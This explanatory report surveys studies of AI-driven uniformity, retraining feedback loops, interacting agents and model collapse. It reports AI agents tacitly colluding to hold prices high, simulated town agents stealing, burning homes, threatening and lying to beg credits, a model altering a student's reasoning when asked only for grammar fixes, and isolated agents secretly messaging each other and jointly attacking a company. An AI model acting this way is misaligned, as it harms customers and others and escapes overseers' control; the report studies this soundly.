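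Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Any two metaphors about time share a topic and a form, so they will look more similar to each other than to a recipe. They instead measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained, because the pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

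The re-evaluation also disputes the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They describe this as one dominant idea with many rare ones. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. This makes the example less representative, but most answers about time still used the same metaphor.

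Neither team compared the models with people given the same requests. A model that compares time to a river 80 times out of 100 is hardly less varied than people if 75 out of 100 of them would do the same, but far less varied if only 20 would. Without people's answers, nobody can say how much variety people would lose by adopting the models' suggestions. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence does not establish that the hivemind is real, but they leave open whether it is. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users have some control over what they get.

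Uniform suggestions matter less if people change them before using them, so Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied finished work. He analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. His simplest example is the random seed, which programmers can set to almost any number. Many choose 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. According to his fitted trend, the share of seed-setting submissions that used 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92 per cent by May 2026.

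Burtch then measured similarity within each contest by comparing the literal text of programs, such as variable names, and by using a network that represents what a program is trying to do. On test programs, the second method matched those that took the same approach under different variable names. After ChatGPT's release, submissions became steadily more alike in their text, but Burtch found no significant convergence in approach. He found the same among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners cannot explain the result.

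The evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that text converged. On one measure, the average distance between programs, the confidence interval for approach includes a monthly decline as large as the one for text. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions the programs vary in, shows a clearer difference between approach and text. Contests with more signs of AI use also had slightly more similar approaches, although the association was about half as strong as for text. The data are consistent with either no convergence in approach or a small amount.

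Burtch argues that choices converge when people leave them to the AI. A Kaggle contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not how to load the data or which random seed to set. Kaggle rewards contestants for finding a better approach than their rivals, but people in many other settings have less reason to look for one. Someone who only wants a letter written, for example, may leave both the argument and the wording to the model.

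Abdulhai and colleagues found signs of this in essays. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Essays by those who relied on it heavily were nearly 70 per cent more likely to stay neutral. Heavy users also reported more often that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and 12 refused to let it generate any text. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the chatbot write and more likely to stay neutral, so the comparison does not prove that the chatbot changed anyone's position.

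Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 students had written essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays in different ways, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When told to correct the grammar, a model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

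This is good evidence that the tools can change meaning as well as wording. It does not show how often such changes remain in finished work, because the students could not reject them. Burtch's contestants could test their programs and see their rank, and they apparently kept control of the main decisions. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much people delegate and how carefully they check the result. A forecaster would then need to measure delegation separately for each kind of work.

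### What retraining would add

Studies of finished work do not show whether later models become more uniform by learning from it. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine this step mathematically. They assume that each writer has a preferred style r and that the model has a style q. If λ is the strength of the pressure to conform to the model, the writer's style eventually settles at

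p = (1 − λ)·r + λ·q

Suppose two writers prefer to use a phrase in 10 and 50 per cent of their messages, and λ is 0.5. If the model always uses the phrase in 80 per cent of messages, the writers settle at 45 and 65 per cent. If the company keeps retraining the model on both writers' messages equally, the model settles at 30 per cent and the writers at 20 and 40. Retraining changes the rate the writers move towards but not the gap between them, which falls from 40 points to 20 in both cases.

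Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds in general when everyone feels the same pressure to conform. In their model, the shared assistant reduces variety even if nobody retrains it. Personalised assistants, which learn partly from the individual writer, can preserve differences. The researchers also show that people may conform more than is good for the group, because each writer gains from sounding clear and fluent but ignores the value that a distinctive style has for others.

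The result depends on the assumption that writers' preferences never change. If each writer came to prefer the style they had settled into, the gap in the example would keep halving, from 20 points to 10 and then 5, which would be much closer to lock-in. Glickman and Sharot's participants did change their own judgements, but over a single task, and it is not known how long the change lasted. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations with artificial data, so they measured neither λ nor the stability of people's preferences.

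### Which links researchers have measured

Researchers have best measured how a model's output affects people's behaviour, because they can randomise what people see and compare their answers. They have also measured how people's answers affect a new model, as when Glickman and Sharot trained a network on the first group's judgements. Few studies connect the two effects through repeated retraining. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI trained a model on users' reactions and then saw how users responded, but it published no figures for estimating the strength of the loop. Burtch's programs and the students' essays provide no evidence about later models.

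An experiment could follow the whole feedback loop by combining Glickman and Sharot's task with the parallel worlds of the music market study. Researchers would train a network on one group's answers, show the network's answers to a second group, train a new network on the second group's own judgements, and continue for ten rounds. They would run eight such chains from the same starting data, and eight more in which the original network never changed.

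If bias grew more in the retrained chains than in the others, retraining would be adding to the effect. Researchers could use the measured response to forecast the result if all eight retrained chains ended with a similar bias. If the chains ended far apart, even a perfect measurement of the average response would not let researchers predict how any one of them would end.

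## What happens when many networks act on one another

A network used by one company will often interact with networks used by others. A shop's pricing program, for example, may compete with rivals' pricing programs. Networks can affect one another by trading in the same market, exchanging messages, or producing text that developers use to train other networks. Developers mostly test networks one at a time, and these tests may not predict what a group will do. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders would have had no reason to lock up ramps without seekers who used them.

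### Trading programs in the Flash Crash

Programs that looked harmless separately did damage together well before modern language models existed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by two American financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

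Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report at length and analyse the trading records. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Every resale added to the trading volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by placing more orders (CNNMoney, 2010).

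A simplified model shows how the two kinds of program could drive each other. Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to m trades in all, counting resales. The volume V then follows

Vₙ₊₁ = B + 0.09·m·Vₙ

If m is 5, volume settles at 1.8 times B. If m is 10, it settles at 10 times B, and if m is above 11.1, it grows until something stops it. Whether volume settles depends on the product of m and the 9 per cent, and no single program contains both numbers. The 9 per cent came from the seller, while m depended on the high-frequency traders.

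The selling program's 9 per cent limit would probably have looked cautious if tested in a calm market. Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency trading also does little harm in calm conditions, when it slightly speeds up price changes, but can make a fall worse when sellers far outnumber buyers. They conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

The selling program relied on trading volume, but this was a poor guide to how easily the market could absorb more sales. By 2:45, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, although trading was extremely heavy. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog that reprints the report's conclusions, includes the warning that high volume does not reliably indicate plenty of willing buyers and sellers.

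An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. The safeguard did not depend on anyone forecasting the crash. But it covered only one market, and the disruption had already spread. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

Kertész and colleagues report that interactions among simulated traders can produce bubbles and sudden changes of market regime without an outside shock of the same form. However, many different assumptions reproduce these patterns, so a simulated crash does not establish what caused a real one.

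### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) studied a slower form of interaction, in which programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not exchange messages. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

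To see why this can pay, suppose two shops each earn 10 a week at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 16 in the first week, but the rival then matches the cut and both earn 6 a week afterwards. If a program values next week's money at δ times this week's, keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is worth more whenever δ is above 0.6.

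The same program would do better to undercut a rival whose price never changed. A test against such a rival would therefore suggest that the program competes vigorously, even though it would not do so in a market where the rival responds.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents based on language models also quickly reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Concern about starting a price war contributed to this. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed prices, so results from testing a model under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

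The effect also depends on the number and type of agents in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient language-model agents settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level when there were two of them, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Agents told to care mainly about immediate profit priced competitively. A language-model agent and a Q-learning program did not sustain high prices within 1,000 rounds, apparently because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language-model agent's attempts to cooperate.

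This pairing combined two different kinds of algorithm, so it does not show that a variety of programs protects customers in general. Language models from different companies might interpret one another's price signals well enough to keep prices high, so researchers would have to test those mixtures separately. The percentages do not estimate what shoppers pay, because all these markets were simulated.

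### Conventions that no single agent preferred

Agents that exchange messages can also develop shared habits. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this with a naming game. In each round, two agents from a group each picked a name from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. Each group still settled on a single name.

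If names were chosen purely by chance, each should win about equally often over many repetitions. Some won much more often, even where agents with no earlier rounds to draw on had shown no preference. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

A small invented model shows how it can arise. Suppose agents choose between names A and B, and at first half choose each. After a match, both agents keep their name. After a mismatch, each agent picks A next time with a probability of 60 per cent, whichever name it used before. If y is the share of agents using A, a share 2y(1 − y) will be in mismatched pairs, so

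yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + 0.2·yₙ(1 − yₙ)

The share rises from 50 to 55 per cent after one round and to 89 per cent after ten. A test of first choices would show a perfect balance. But giving a single agent an invented record of a mismatch would reveal the 60 per cent, and the formula would then predict the winner. In this example, researchers can predict the group's behaviour from its members' behaviour if they test the members in the situation that the group creates.

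Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number needed varied widely between models, so an operator could not assume it would stay the same after replacing one model with another.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, publish articles, trade credits and vote on laws. They needed credits to restore their energy, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three. In each of four towns, every agent ran on the same language model. The fifth town had two agents based on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

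Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which Verdict describes as a builder of agent systems for businesses. The company argues that such systems need formally verified safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers report that they ran each configuration "several times" and that the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They don't say how many runs they did, and their figures come from one run per world.

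| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The crime figures come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account. Its breakdown for the mixed world adds up to only 237. The paper also lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, a Gemini-based agent, in one place and 56 in another. The differences between worlds are so large that these discrepancies barely affect the comparison, but they make any finding that rests on a few events less secure.

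The best-known example is that Claude agents broke none of these rules in their own world but broke them three times in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. One agent, Kade, committed all three violations on the tenth day. After Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world without a violation. At its mixed-world rate, it would be expected to commit 1.3 violations in that many actions, and it would commit none about a quarter of the time by chance. The clean record of the other nine Claude agents makes it more likely that the worlds really differ. Still, the evidence comes from a single quarrel in a single run.

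Akkil and colleagues call the change "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade may have had a tendency from the start to retaliate if someone burned down its home, since nobody did that in the Claude world. Developers could test for this tendency by having a scripted agent burn down the home of a single Claude agent.

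Claude agents also sometimes misbehaved among themselves. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits. In the Claude world, they confirmed 18 cases of an agent begging for credits by falsely claiming to have none, the highest total of any world. In the mixed world they confirmed 12 deceptions, none by Claude agents, but that world had only two Claude agents.

Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction, breaking the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own world and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Peaceful neighbours may have restrained them, but the Grok agents also had different roles in the two worlds. For example, the first fight in the Grok world involved Anchor, an agent instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", which ran on Gemini in the mixed world.

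We can use the published rates to test roughly whether the separate worlds could have predicted the mixed one. Multiplying each model's violation rate in its own world by the number of actions it took in the mixed world gives a forecast of about 390 violations, whereas the paper reports 237, about 40 per cent fewer. The forecast correctly attributes most violations to Gemini agents, but puts their share at 72 per cent instead of the actual 92. It also does not predict Kade's three violations. Even this forecast could not have been made beforehand, because the number of actions each model took depended on how long its agents survived.

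Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to Emergence AI's account, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. That left fewer agents to commit crimes or be victims of them.

The town's design also affected the results. The agents needed influence, and their instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it, while warning that violence was a crime. The same models might have had very different crime rates in a town with a different design. The company has released the prompts and logs of these runs, so other researchers can check the counts and change the design.

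AI agents have also coordinated through messages outside simulations. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face the month before.

### Training on the output of other models

Models can also affect one another without running at the same time. The web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and developers train new models on text from the web. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repeating this over many generations. They fine-tuned a small language model on ordinary text, then fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before. Quality fell with each generation, a decline they call "model collapse". By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with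 tails of various colours when given a prompt about medieval church architecture.

When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. Suppose that 1 of 100 descriptions of birds is about a nightjar. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new descriptions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being about a nightjar. The chance that none of them is about a nightjar is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one will encounter the bird. The chance that nightjars have disappeared rises to about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. A bird that appears in half the descriptions has almost no chance of disappearing within ten generations.

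Ordinary tests of each model could easily miss this loss. A model that knows nothing about nightjars will still do well on about 99 of 100 randomly chosen questions about birds. A developer would have to test rare cases separately and compare several generations of models to notice those cases disappearing.

The example assumes that each generation's text replaces everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers usually keep their old data and add to it. They compared the two practices in linear regression, a statistical method simple enough for an exact analysis. Let E be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. If each new data set replaces the last, the error after n generations is

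n·E

If the developer keeps all the data and adds an equal amount each time, the error is at most

E·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulates, each generation adds less error than the last because its text is a smaller part of the whole, so the total error never exceeds 1.65 times E, no matter how many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is at most 1.55 times E with accumulation, compared with 10 times E with replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models and image generators both ways, and performance deteriorated only when new data replaced the old. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

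In the bird example, if developers keep the original 100 descriptions, the nightjar can become rarer but cannot disappear. Even if no model ever mentioned it again, it would still be in 1 of 1,100 descriptions after ten generations. A developer who could train on only 100 of these would probably miss it, but a later developer could still find it. Collapse is therefore a risk when developers discard human data, but using synthetic text does not make it inevitable.

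Models can grow more alike even when they avoid collapse. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama on about 1,000 examples, including a few metaphors written by another model, Claude. When a metaphor used an image that Llama already tended to use, such as time as a river, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of Llama's later answers, depending on the topic. When Claude's metaphor compared time to a sandwich, Llama did not adopt the comparison from one example, but did when the same example appeared five to seven times.

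In this experiment, one model's output mainly strengthened tendencies that the other already had. If models from different companies share such tendencies, training them on one another's text would reinforce those tendencies, and a mixture of the models would be less varied than one would expect from the number of models in it. The experiment used only one small model and five topics, so the result is preliminary.

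### Where people come in, and what more runs would settle

All of these groups include people as well as networks. In markets, people choose a program's goal and limits, as the investment company did when it set the 9 per cent rule. Customers also respond to prices, and if enough of them stop buying, a high price is no longer profitable. In message exchanges, people write the instructions and decide which agents may contact one another.

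People decide which model outputs to publish and which data to keep for training. They also write the new text that is supposed to prevent collapse, but if language models are making their writing more uniform, recent human text will be a weaker safeguard than older text. A developer would need to record when people wrote each text and whether they used a model, because this is often impossible to establish afterwards.

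More runs with different mixtures would show how far group behaviour can be predicted. Researchers could put 0, 2, 5, 8 or 10 Claude agents in a town of ten, fill the rest with Gemini agents, and rotate the roles so that no model always gets the quarrelsome ones. Before each set of runs, they would publish one forecast based on single-model worlds and another based on tests of single agents in scripted situations, including provocation.

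The number of runs matters because collapses may be rare. If a mixture completes three runs without collapsing, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 30 runs without a collapse, the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

If the second forecast was right and the first was wrong, the usual tests of single agents would be too narrow, but better tests could solve the problem. Researchers could also remove the arsonist halfway through some runs. If the Claude agents then stopped stealing, they had probably been retaliating, whereas continued stealing would be evidence that a norm had spread.

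As with repeated retraining, the spread of results would matter as much as the average. If half of 30 runs with five Claude agents produced fewer than 10 crimes and the other half more than 500, an operator could estimate the odds of each outcome but could not predict from the agents alone which one the next run would produce.
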